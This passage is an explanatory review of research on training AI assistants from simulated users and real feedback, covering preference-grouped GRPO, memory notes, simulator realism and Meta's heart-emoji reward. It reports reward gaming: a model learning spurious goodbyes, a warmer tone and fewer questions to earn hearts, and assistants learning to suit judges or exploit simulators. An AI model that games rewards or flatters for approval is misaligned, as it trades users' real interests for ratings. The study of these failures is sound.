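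Suppose conversations with advice-seekers score 0.8 on average and conversations with people like the student score 0.3. A method that compares every score with the overall average of 0.55 will reinforce a worse-than-usual conversation with an advice-seeker that scores 0.7 and discourage an unusually good one with the student that scores 0.5. The assistant gets credit for having an easy user and becomes less likely to repeat what it did well for the difficult one.

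Ordinary GRPO avoids this by comparing attempts with the same user, but it has trouble with the spread of the scores. If four attempts score 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.72, their standard deviation is tiny, and the last attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 for a difference that may mean nothing. The Amazon team's method, preference-batched GRPO, changes only the number it divides by:

advantage = (score − average for this user and opening message) ÷ spread across all users with the same kind of preference

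If the spread across the student's preference group is 0.1, the attempt that scored 0.72 gets an advantage of 0.15 instead of 1.7. The method doesn't penalise the assistant for getting a difficult user, because the average still comes from attempts with the same user.

On 100 new simulated people, the success rate was 63.8% with the new method, 54.6% with ordinary GRPO and 38.5% with REINFORCE++, which compares scores across all users. The team calls these findings preliminary. One language model did all the scoring, with no check against human judgment. The comparison also doesn't show that grouping people by preference caused the improvement. Keeping each user's own average but dividing by a spread taken from all 128 people would also have steadied the numbers, and the team doesn't report trying it.

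Wang, Peters and colleagues at Apple (2026) also group users by preference in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, but they take both the average and the spread from the group's past scores. If all four attempts with the student score 0.2 when her group usually gets 0.3, their method discourages all four, whereas under the Amazon method the model learns nothing because the scores are equal. But the Apple method will also penalise good attempts at an unusually hard request. When tested on predicting which of four films a person would watch next, it reached 65.8% accuracy, against 63.8% for ordinary GRPO.

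Training with either method requires knowing which group each user belongs to. The Amazon team knew this because it wrote its users' preferences. For the film test, the Apple team grouped people by their profiles, which helps only if people with similar profiles want similar things.

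## Learning preferences across many sessions

Most of the methods so far train an assistant on one conversation at a time. But people return to the same assistant for months, and it starts from nothing each time unless the system keeps some record. Full histories soon get long, so many systems have the model write notes after each conversation and read them at the start of the next. Training can reinforce good note-writing much as it reinforces good questions, but notes are harder to score because they can only help in later conversations.

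### Users who insist

*MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tests preference learning across sessions with simulated users who are strict about how the assistant talks to them. Each of the 100 users has three preferences drawn at random from a list, such as replies of at most three sentences, an example with every explanation, or one small step at a time. They bring 20 problems from each of five sets covering maths, logic, general knowledge and medicine, one per session. Only the user can see the problem. The user keeps a draft answer, and the session succeeds if the final draft is correct.

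The user updates the draft only after a reply that is helpful and respects all three preferences. If a correct explanation runs to four sentences, a user who wants three ignores it and asks for a shorter one. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that real people can often use such help anyway. Under this strict rule, every ignored preference delays the next update to the draft, and the messages in which the user insists on a preference provide a clear record of what they want.

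After each session, the assistant rewrites its notes on the user's preferences. To train this, the model writes eight versions of the notes for the same conversation. An LLM judge reads the messages in which the user insisted on something, along with a reference set of notes, and scores each version from 0 to 3. Notes score 3 if they cover every preference, describe how to satisfy each one and contain nothing made up. Correct formatting adds a small amount to the score. GRPO then compares the eight totals, which don't depend on what happens in the next session.

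| Model | Success without notes (%) | With notes (%) | With trained notes (%) | User corrections per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.2 | 35.2 | 39.6 | 2.67 / 2.62 / 2.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0 | 35.5 | 36.8 | 2.63 / 2.11 / 1.85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.8 | 46.4 | not trained | 2.98 / 1.96 |

The smaller models gained from training, and Qwen's notes didn't help without it. However, both models first learned to imitate example notes, and Mehri and colleagues don't report results for that step alone, so reinforcement learning may account for only part of the gain. Notes also worked better than giving the model all the earlier conversations. On the medical questions, the 70B model succeeded 50.0% of the time with notes, 45.8% with no memory, and 44.1% with the full history.

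Mehri and colleagues also ran a study with 19 people from their university, who each completed three consecutive sessions both with and without the assistant's notes. By the third session, average satisfaction on coding tasks was 3.89 out of 5 with notes and 2.63 without. When the three sessions mixed writing, maths and coding, the averages were 4.26 and 2.53. Much of each gap arose because satisfaction without notes fell, by 1.16 points over the three coding sessions and 0.84 over the mixed ones, probably because people grew tired of repeating themselves. The researchers had assigned participants their preferences and told them to enforce these in every session, which made repetition likely. The study also only compared having notes with not having them, so it doesn't show whether people benefit from the training. Some participants said that restating a preference still worked better than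 relying on the notes.

### A complete note is not yet better help

That complaint points to a weakness in the reward, which is based on the assumption that an assistant with complete notes will follow them. Mehri and colleagues also tested how much complete information helps. The 70B model succeeded 62.3% of the time with simulated users who had no preferences about style, and 41.8% with the strict users. When the researchers gave the model each user's exact preferences at the start, success rose only to 46.3%, and users still had to correct it 1.6 times per session. Knowing the preferences recovered less than a quarter of the 20.5-point drop. The rest came from the model failing to follow them, or solving problems less well while trying to.

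*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in coding agents. Across six models, agents followed 31.6% of users' known preferences without any reminder and 55.0% when given all the rules. They reached 70.1% with rules that specified when they applied and a checker that tested the agents' work against them.

The coverage reward may also encourage forgetting. Suppose the notes record that a user wants short replies, and the assistant now gives them. The user has no reason to mention length again, so the judge sees no message about it. The updated notes can then omit this preference and still cover everything the user insisted on in that session. The model is instructed to keep useful information from earlier sessions, but the reward enforces this only if the reference notes include that information.

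An alternative is to reward notes for later results, but according to *Mem-T* (2026), building up a memory can take hundreds of steps before any reward arrives, and most of what the model stores is irrelevant to a given question. *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes a simple solution, which is to reward each note-writing session with the average score of the question-answering sessions that follow.

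A delayed score also makes GRPO's comparisons unfair. Suppose one attempt records in the first session that the user is allergic to nuts, and another doesn't. Both write equally good notes in the second session, but the first attempt earns a higher final score, so GRPO reinforces its second-session notes and discourages the other attempt's equally good ones. To avoid this, *Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) also reruns single sessions several times from the same saved notes, so that only the new notes differ. It rewards notes for how well a model can answer later questions from them, and subtracts a penalty if they grow too long.

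That reward measures recall, which isn't the same as helping the user either. Mem0, a memory system that tends to store facts, raised the 70B model's success rate in MultiSessionCollab to 43.3%, while notes about how to treat the user raised it to 46.4%. The most direct reward would come from running the next session with each version of the notes. With eight versions and sessions of up to ten turns, scoring one update could take 80 simulated turns, and recording a preference that didn't come up in that session would still earn no reward.

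### PEARL: gathering preferences, then acting on them

Later results are easier to use when every session ends in a decision with a known right answer. *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a calendar assistant that must accept exactly one of five overlapping events in each round. The simulated user's choices follow hidden priorities that go with their job. A PhD student, for example, might prioritize an equipment check over a reading group. The assistant sees the user's past decisions and keeps up to ten short strategies in a list called the Strategy Hub, which it can read or rewrite before deciding.

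In every round, the assistant earns a reward for a valid answer and another for choosing the right event. Two further rewards change in weight over the *N* rounds of training. One is for using the hub, and the other is for placing the right event high in a ranking of all five. At round *t*, the weights are

hub: 0.5 × (1 − *t* ÷ *N*)  ranking: 0.5 × (*t* ÷ *N*)

With 20 rounds, the hub has a weight of 0.4 and the ranking a weight of 0.1 in round 4. By round 16, the weights have swapped. The idea is that an assistant that barely knows the user can't rank events well yet, so it should first collect evidence.

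PEARL gives the hub reward for any valid use of the hub, regardless of what the strategies contain. Good strategies are rewarded indirectly, because PEARL scores each round by adding up the rewards from that round to the end, discounting later ones. A strategy written in round 3 can therefore get credit for a correct choice in round 15, which isn't possible with the coverage reward in MultiSessionCollab.

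These sums differ from round to round for reasons unrelated to the assistant's choices. The sum for round 1 covers 20 rounds and the sum for round 20 covers one, and the weights change in between. Early rounds are also noisier, because the assistant is still guessing at the user's priorities. PEARL therefore compares each round only with the same round of other attempts on the same calendar. This doesn't solve the problem Yan and colleagues describe, because by round 15 each attempt has its own list of strategies.

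Over 104 decisions, the untrained model, Qwen3-4B, chose the wrong event 45% of the time, and access to the hub lowered this only to 41%. Fine-tuning on correct decisions lowered the error rate to 27%, and PEARL lowered it to 12%. The much larger GPT-5, without special training, was wrong 35% of the time. PEARL's error rate fell by 76% from the first quarter of the decisions to the last, compared with 32.5% for the fine-tuned model. If the fall was steady, PEARL's error rate went from about one in five to one in twenty. PEARL had trained on only 20 rounds at a time, so what it learned carried over to a much longer series.

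Li, Kim and colleagues don't report results without the changing weights or with rounds compared together, so it isn't clear how much either design choice contributes. Some of the improvement may also come from learning what people in a given job usually prioritise, because the assistant can see the organisation chart. Its users' priorities never change, and no user turns down a meeting just because they are tired.

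### When a stored preference goes out of date

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models handle changes in users' preferences. Its 360 simulated users each have about six months of conversations, during which life events sometimes change what they want. The user mentions the event but not the new preference. The model must later choose which of five replies suits the user now. When a preference has changed, one of the five replies usually fits the old preference.

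In one example, a restaurant owner goes through a breakup in September and asks the assistant to comfort her with stories that use calm imagery. An assistant that keeps notes might write "For emotional support, tell stories", which would be accurate and complete. Over the next two months, her restaurant has a fire and she wins a national heritage award. In December, nervous about a radio debate the next day, she asks for a confidence boost. The assistant follows its note and tells a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall at dawn. But she now prefers step-by-step plans, so the right reply gives her three things to do.

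How far should an assistant trust a note like that? Li, Paranjape and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and found that 17.5% of the life events they had planned came with large shifts in several related preferences. On average, 2.6 of the six preferences they tracked for such an event moved, so the chance for any one of them was about 8% per event. After three events, a note would still be right with a probability of about 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92, or 0.78. Stories would remain the best guess. But if a question costs 0.1, as in the earlier example of A and B, the assistant should ask whenever its best guess has less than a 0.9 chance of being right. Here it should ask whether she wants a story or a plan. (The 8% is rough, and an unplanned fire may change people more than a planned event does.)

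HorizonBench doesn't let models ask questions. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the test correctly, and ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without the history. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated one 29.2% of the time on average, and the highest rate for any model was 37.8%. All 25 models exceeded the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong options, but by a small margin on average. Accuracy was also only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so most errors in this test have causes other than reliance on outdated preferences.

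A smaller test with two newer models isolates the problem better. It uses 200 questions about changed preferences and varies what the model reads.

| What the model reads | GPT-6 Astra (% correct) | Gemini 4 Argon (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5 | 63.5 |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0 | 58.0 |
| The same, plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0 | 69.0 |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5 | 42.0 |

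Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, but stating the change did. The models' errors therefore came more from failing to infer the change than from failing to find the evidence. With only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra chose the outdated preference in 76 of the 200 cases and Gemini 4 Argon in 47. People can usually infer the change. When three annotators saw the old preference and what the user said about the event, the majority picked the intended new preference in 87% of cases.

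Notes made the models less accurate, even when the instructions were to record any preference that had changed. Gemini chose the outdated preference 31.5% of the time when working from its notes, up from 23.5%. This is probably because a model that misses a change records the old preference as a fact and leaves out the event that would have cast doubt on it. A note that recorded when and why the user wanted stories would preserve some of that evidence. Training on HorizonBench, however, could teach a model to abandon good notes too readily, because about 59% of the benchmark's questions concern changed preferences, far more than seems normal from the human data.

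Changes are easier to follow when the user reacts to them. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) describes a tutor that trained only with students whose preferences stayed fixed. It still adapted when a simulated student's preference switched during a lesson, because the student's next reply reflected the new one. (In all these tests the change comes from outside. An assistant that changes the user's preferences itself raises a different problem.)

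### Preferences that surface during the work

Some preferences are missing from the notes because the user doesn't have them yet. *AcCoRD* (2026) tests this within single shopping and travel tasks. Someone buying running shoes may never have heard of carbon-fibre plates, but may want the plates once the assistant mentions a shoe that has them. Asking such a user what they want isn't enough, so the assistant also has to show them what is available, as with the simulated users in DiscoverLLM.

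Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested, scored 0.80 out of 1 in shopping on preferences that users had left out, and 0.23 on those that only new information could trigger. In travel, the scores were 0.88 and 0.65. Every model satisfied all the preferences in fewer than 30% of tasks. Prompting the models to consider their uncertainty before each step didn't reliably help. The shopping score for triggered preferences depends partly on luck, since the simulated user reveals one only if the assistant happens to mention the relevant feature among more than a million products.

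Other users in AcCoRD have to take a substitute because what they want isn't available. One asks for strawberry protein powder but will accept vanilla if there is no strawberry. AcCoRD has no later sessions with the same users, but an assistant that keeps notes would have to record why this user bought vanilla. If it records only that they prefer vanilla, it will order the wrong flavour once strawberry is back in stock.

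## Does training on simulated users help real ones?

Nearly all the assistants described so far learned from language models playing users, and researchers tested most of them on similar language models. Roboticists use the term "sim-to-real gap" for the difference between performance in a simulator and in the real world. In May 2026, Suh and colleagues at Berkeley measured the equivalent gap for assistants. They trained several copies of one assistant, each with a different simulated user, and had 283 people compare them.

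### The user as the training environment

In reinforcement learning, the environment is whatever responds to the model's actions. For an assistant, that is mostly the user, whose replies determine which conversations the assistant learns from and how much reward each kind of behaviour gets.

In the earlier example, a request could mean A or B, the better guess is right 60% of the time, and asking a question lowers the score by 0.1. If simulated users always answer, asking scores 0.9 on average and guessing scores 0.6. But if only one real user in five answers, and the assistant has to guess for the rest, asking scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.58, slightly worse than guessing immediately. An assistant trained on the simulated users would therefore learn to ask these real users when it should guess.

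Language models prompted to play users tend to be easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. The simulators gave complete information early and showed little real uncertainty. When the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. The assistant also succeeded more often with simulators than with people.

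### Four simulated users

Suh and colleagues built all four of their simulators from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The basic one uses CollabLLM's prompt and writes every user message. The second writes every user message except the first, which comes from WildChat, a large collection of real people's conversations with OpenAI's models. The third also gets a random personality, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.

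The fourth simulator also starts from a real opening message, but it has no instructions about how users behave. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned it on the user's side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations, so it learned to predict what a person wrote next and when they left. In one training example, someone asks for a website as a PDF, gets a list of steps, and replies "Can you do that for me?" The assistant explains that it can't, and the user leaves. The prompted simulators almost never ended a conversation on their own.

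Everything else stayed the same. The assistant was Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, trained with GRPO. Two LLM judges scored each finished conversation for helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the reward was their average score. Another model read the original conversation and summarized what the user wanted. Only the judges and the simulated user saw this summary, so the assistant had to work out the goal itself.

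The assistant may not have had much to infer. In the PDF example, according to the summary, the user wants to convert a website into a PDF, and the user asks for almost exactly that in the opening message. The study is therefore a better test of how well an assistant handles ordinary conversation than of how well it uncovers hidden details.

### What people preferred

Each participant wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least five turns. At every turn, two anonymous assistants replied side by side, the participant chose one reply, and the conversation continued from there. At least 90 participants compared each pair of assistants, making at least 450 choices in total, and ties counted as half a win.

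The assistant trained on the basic prompted simulator won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained model, which is indistinguishable from chance. The one trained on the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained model and 57.3% against the other trained assistant, a clear but moderate preference.

Participants often described the winning assistant's replies as personal and attentive to context, though some found them too long or too literary. They liked the thoroughness of the assistant trained on the basic simulator, but called its writing stiff and complained about the bullet points.

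The format may put assistants that ask questions at a disadvantage. Participants compare a question with a finished draft on the same screen, and if they choose the question, both assistants can use the answer in the next turn. The percentages measure which reply people preferred at each step, not how good a document either assistant would have produced alone.

This study included only the weakest of the three prompted simulators. Suh and colleagues compared all of them on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations that they kept out of training. The assistant writes one reply to the user's last message, and three LLM judges that were not used in training check it against about 11 requirements.

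| Assistant trained with | WildBench requirements met (%) | Wins against untrained, WildBench (%) | Wins against untrained, people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.1 | – | – |
| Basic prompted simulator | 53.6 | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| Prompted, real opening message | 56.6 | 59.9 | – |
| Prompted, real opening and personalities | 57.7 | 61.3 | – |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5 | 68.4 | 58.1 |
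| Real conversations, no simulator | 61.0 | 67.9 | – |

Training with the best prompted simulator produced nearly two-thirds of the improvement that training with the fine-tuned one did, so the resulting assistant might also have done better than chance with people. Much of that improvement came from starting with real opening messages, which is an easy change to make. The simulators ranked in the same order when Suh and colleagues repeated the training with a smaller assistant.

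The choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended work. The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator met more of the requirements than the one trained on the basic simulator, by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing. The two assistants did not differ significantly in maths and coding, probably because success there depends more on solving the problem than on dealing with the user.

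### Unfamiliar users and larger simulators

An assistant can also learn the quirks of one simulator. To check for this, Suh and colleagues tested each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained on. One of these, a second fine-tuned simulator based on a separate set of WildChat conversations, was new to all the assistants. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic prompted simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
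|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Prompted, with personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants are almost ten points apart when tested with either fine-tuned simulator, but a developer who tested only with the basic simulator would think they were equally good. In a similar comparison with the prompted simulator that uses real openings, the gap also grew as conversations went on.

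These scores are better for ranking assistants than for estimating how much people will benefit. Even with unfamiliar fine-tuned simulated users, the assistant trained on the basic simulator scored 12 points higher than the untrained model, yet people had no preference between the two. The same judges had supplied the training reward, so some of the 12-point gain may come from the assistant learning to suit those judges.

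A more capable model doesn't always make a better simulated user. When Suh and colleagues replaced the 14-billion-parameter model behind their best prompted simulator with newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the assistants trained with it did not improve significantly. Among fine-tuned simulators, only the largest produced better assistants. Those trained with the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of WildBench requirements, and the first two results were too close to tell apart.

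*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports an exploratory test with simulated shop customers that points the same way. One assistant trained with a customer simulated by a 20-billion-parameter model, and another with a customer simulated by a 120-billion-parameter model. After four passes through the training tasks, each assistant outperformed the other when tested with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 points for the smaller model and 8.8 points for the larger. Each result comes from a single training run and 34 test tasks.

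### The limits of real data

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulated user, on real WildChat histories, using the same judges to score one reply at a time. On WildBench, it matched the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator (last row of the table), which is the paper's most awkward result for user simulators. WildBench favours the assistant trained on real histories, because the test also consists of single replies to real histories. In full conversations with five different simulators, the one trained on simulated conversations scored higher each time, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100.

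Much of the benefit may therefore come from exposure to what real people write, and less from practising whole conversations. Nobody has compared these two assistants in tests with real users. Training on whole conversations still has an advantage in principle for uncovering hidden preferences, because scoring one reply at a time gives the assistant no credit for what the user reveals in answer to its question.

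Fine-tuning a simulator on real messages also works only to the extent that the messages resemble the task. UserLM-8B, another simulator fine-tuned on WildChat, scored 62.0 out of 100 on Zhou and colleagues' index of similarity to real customers. Eleven of the 12 general models in their main comparison scored higher with only a prompt, and groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. UserLM-8B reacted to mistakes fairly realistically but was poor at imitating how customers share information. People chatting to ChatGPT behave differently from customers changing a flight. Suh and colleagues also expect their own simulator to struggle with the long instructions in customer-service tasks.

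Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, started from real customer-service dialogues instead. In their data, 51.24% of customers ended up leaving their contact details. General models prompted to play the same customers did so between 5.8% and 79.7% of the time, depending on the model. Errors that large would distort an assistant's training. If every simulated customer agreed 5.8% of the time, about 62% of GRPO groups of eight attempts would contain no success at all, and an assistant rewarded for getting contact details would learn nothing from them. (Getting the details is also the merchant's goal, and not necessarily the customer's.)

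Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their simulator on the dialogues, then used reinforcement learning to make it match how customers' interest rose and fell over a conversation. It was better than any alternative they tested at predicting which customers would leave their details. *MIMESIS* (2026) supports training in that order. Simulators that went straight to reinforcement learning soon got worse on many of 23 tasks, while those first trained on users' messages were generally more stable.

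A fine-tuned simulator can also become less realistic as the assistant improves. Suh and colleagues' simulator learned from people talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As the assistant changes, it will lead the simulator into conversations unlike those, where the simulator may respond oddly and the assistant may learn to exploit this. Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulations from every turn of real conversations and running each only a little way ahead. But a short simulation may end before a good question has helped.

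### Why prompted simulators may have worked elsewhere

CollabLLM and the picture assistant were both trained on prompted simulators, and both did better with people than their untrained versions did, in studies with 201 and 76 participants respectively. Suh and colleagues' result contrasts especially sharply with CollabLLM's, because they used the same simulator prompt and the same three kinds of writing task. No experiment has isolated the cause of the difference, so the explanations that follow are hypotheses.

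One is that the other two assistants had narrower jobs. Wu and colleagues trained a model on documents and had people write documents with it, while Suh and colleagues trained on whatever WildChat users had asked for and then tested only writing. In a narrow task, a simulator needs to be realistic in only a few respects. The picture assistant relied on users describing what was in front of them when asked, which people did. Its simulator was unrealistic in other ways, such as answering every question, while people usually stopped after a few. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest making a simulated user's patience depend on how much important information is still missing.

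Another possible reason is that both rewards included something checkable, either a reference article or a list of withheld details, so a wrong detail still counted as wrong even if the simulated user was agreeable. Suh and colleagues' judges scored only general helpfulness, and the thorough but stiff drafts that participants described could come from a model that had learned to look complete. This can't be the whole explanation, since training with the same judges produced a better assistant when the simulator was more realistic. CollabLLM's reward also relied partly on a judge.

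The studies may also disagree less than they seem to. CollabLLM's average lead in people's ratings was small, and different people rated each assistant. The confidence interval for Suh and colleagues' basic assistant runs from 46.5% to 54.9%, so a small benefit is possible. The picture assistant was compared with an untrained model that asked poor questions, which made it easier to show an improvement.

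A more direct test would be to train two assistants with CollabLLM's reward, one on its prompted simulator and one on a fine-tuned simulator, and let people write whole documents with each.

### Simulators that rate the assistant

In most of these experiments, a separate judge or a program scores how well the conversation went. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained simulated users to do the scoring themselves. Before each message, the simulator writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a thought and a rating from 1 to 5. The rating can record dissatisfaction that the message barely shows. In one example, a user building a browser extension rates a reply 2 because the assistant has misunderstood the setup, but writes only "try something different".

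The simulators learned to reproduce ratings that Gemini 3.1 Pro had inferred, not ratings given by users. Gemini read the WildChat conversations, including what each person wrote next, and inferred what they had thought of the assistant's reply. It labelled 85% of reactions neutral and only 1.3% as praise, so it usually had little explicit evidence for its guesses.

Naous and colleagues then compared the simulators' ratings with real ones from 909 conversations about maths and document writing. The rank correlation was between 0.38 and 0.40, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relationship. If both sets of ratings followed a bell curve, a simulator with a correlation of 0.4 would agree with people about which of two conversations was better roughly 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Prompted simulators had correlations of 0.24 to 0.34, and at the largest size the difference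 was not significant. A version that wrote only a rating before each message matched Gemini's ratings more closely than the full version, but its messages were less realistic.

Even a noisy signal can train an assistant, because errors partly average out over many conversations. A small Qwen model met 28.8% of WildBench requirements before training and 39.8% after training with a prompted simulator and a separate judge. It met 41.1% after training with the new simulator and the same judge, and 41.4% when the simulator's own ratings replaced the judge's as the reward. That difference is too small to show that the simulator's ratings were better, but using them cut the computation by 55%.

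Here the prompted simulator was only about a point behind, a much smaller gap than Suh and colleagues found. The conversations were shorter, at three turns instead of up to five, which may have given an unrealistic user less time to do harm.

None of this shows that the ratings reliably measure satisfaction. The correlation of 0.4 comes from conversations in which no assistant had been trained to raise the simulator's rating. Training favors replies that score well, including any that the simulator overrates, so the ratings could come to agree less with people's. Naous and colleagues tested the trained assistants only on WildBench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers, and the simulator's preferences had also been trained on that model's guesses. Zhou and colleagues found that prompted simulators rate assistants too generously, with GPT-5.1's overall scores too high by 18% of the scale.

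Even a perfect imitation of users' ratings would measure their satisfaction, not their interests. Naous and colleagues restricted the simulated thoughts to things a user could notice, such as the wrong format or a skipped instruction, and excluded facts a user couldn't realistically check. That makes the simulation more faithful. But in the earlier tax example, a faithful simulated user who wanted "just the number" would rate the 2018 figure highly, even though the company could no longer claim the loss. A separate judge with access to the tax rules could mark that answer down.

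## Training on real users' reactions at Meta and OpenAI

A company with a popular assistant doesn't need to simulate users, because it has millions of conversations with real ones. Training on these removes the simulator's errors, but the company still has to decide which of the users' reactions to reward. Meta trained a chatbot to get heart emojis from users. OpenAI trained an update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with an added reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and withdrew the update within days.

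### Why Meta chose the heart

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart to it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared hearts with thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as possible training signals. They wanted a reaction that was easy to interpret, common enough to learn from, and related to longer-term satisfaction, which they judged by whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day.

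Users who hearted ten percentage points more of the replies they received on the first day had 8% higher odds of coming back. The odds were 5% higher for the same difference in thumbs-up clicks and 7% lower for thumbs-down clicks. The comparison controlled for the number of prompts users had sent and images they had requested.

These effects are small. If half of new users come back, 8% higher odds means 52% do, and ten percentage points is a huge difference when only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The link is also only a correlation. People who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often, in which case writing replies that attract hearts wouldn't bring anyone back. The live test that followed measured hearts, so it can't show whether such replies make users return.

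### Predicting a rare reaction

Users put hearts on only 0.1% of replies, so a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. Han and colleagues therefore built a training set of a million replies in which 10% had hearts. They used it to train a reward model called P[Love], based on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. The model uses the latest reply and up to ten turns of conversation to estimate the probability of a heart.

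Including so many hearts in the training set inflates the estimates. A reply with an estimated 50% chance of a heart would get one only about 0.9% of the time in normal use. This does little harm, because training depends on which replies score higher than others, and the inflation doesn't change that.

Given one reply that got a heart and one that didn't, P[Love] scores the first higher about 85% of the time. It also predicted the effect of new models well. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot and the changes in hearts when real users tried them. None of these versions had been trained directly to earn hearts.

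P[Love] was good at predicting hearts, but a heart can mean several things. People gave hearts to encouraging messages, friendly endings and factual answers they thought were correct. P[Love] was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also tended to give refusals low scores, even when they were appropriate, because people rarely heart a refusal. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, so an answer that someone found useful but didn't heart had the same label as a useless one.

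### What the live test found

Han and colleagues trained three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. All three had a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both learned from expert annotators' judgments. The versions differed in the weight on P[Love], which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, and training reinforced the best one.

Each reward had its own set of prompts. P[Love] scored replies to real users' messages, the safety reward scored replies to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and the helpfulness reward scored replies to instructions and reasoning problems. A reply that scored well on P[Love] therefore didn't also have to score well for helpfulness. The other two rewards could limit the effect of P[Love] only indirectly, because all three trained the same model.

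Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The helpfulness and safety figures in the table come from separate tests on fixed prompts.

| Weight on P[Love] | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations (%) | Replies containing "bye" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7 | 2.8 |

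Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 and 1,280. The smaller increase is uncertain, and the larger one much less so. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from about 1% to 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person can give many hearts.

The gains were greatest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length.

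Han and colleagues report falls in helpfulness of 4% and 16%, but the absolute differences are more informative because this kind of score has no natural zero. If the scores are on the reward model's original scale, a gap of 0.07 implies that annotators would prefer the reply from the version without P[Love] about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 implies about 56%. In their summary, Han and colleagues describe helpfulness and safety as maintained. For helpfulness, that is reasonable at the lower weight but generous at the higher one.

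### More goodbyes and fewer questions

People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get one as an average message. The heart may have been thanks for the whole conversation, but the label was attached to the last reply. The model learned to say goodbye from this credit assignment error. In one example, a user returns to an earlier conversation with a greeting, and the model replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, the version with the highest weight answers several messages of gibberish in a row with "Bye!" and good wishes.

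The extra goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. If a message with "bye" is twice as likely to get a heart, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to total hearts. Most of the increase probably came from the warmer tone. Training can evidently teach a model an annoying habit even when the habit raises reward only slightly.

Both versions trained with P[Love] also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues counted questions at the end of a reply, such as "How can I help you further?", which many users won't mind losing. They didn't count clarifying questions separately, so the study doesn't show that the assistant stopped asking for information it needed. But the repeated goodbyes were most common when the user's message was unclear, which is when a clarifying question would be most useful. In one pair of replies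 to an unhappy user, the reply with the higher P[Love] score leaves out the closing question "What's on your mind?" and offers a list of resources instead.

Hearts probably discourage clarifying questions, as other ratings of single replies do. Suppose users heart 0.2% of correct answers and nothing else. In the earlier example of A and B, where the better guess is right 60% of the time, a guess has a 0.12% chance of getting a heart. A clarifying question has no chance, although the correct answer that follows it has a 0.2% chance.

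But Meta's live test measured hearts per reply. The conversation with the question takes two replies, so its rate is 0.1% per reply, still below the 0.12% for guessing (assuming users leave after a wrong guess). A company choosing between two assistants by this measure would pick the one that guesses, even though the other satisfies more people. To avoid this, it would have to count hearts per conversation or per task.

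Han and colleagues limited the goodbyes mainly by trying different weights. The lower weight avoided the repetitive farewells, although "bye" still became almost three times as common. For future work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. That should stop the model from saying goodbye to someone who has just arrived. Training might still discourage clarifying questions, because the helpfulness reward also scores one reply at a time.

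### The GPT-4o update

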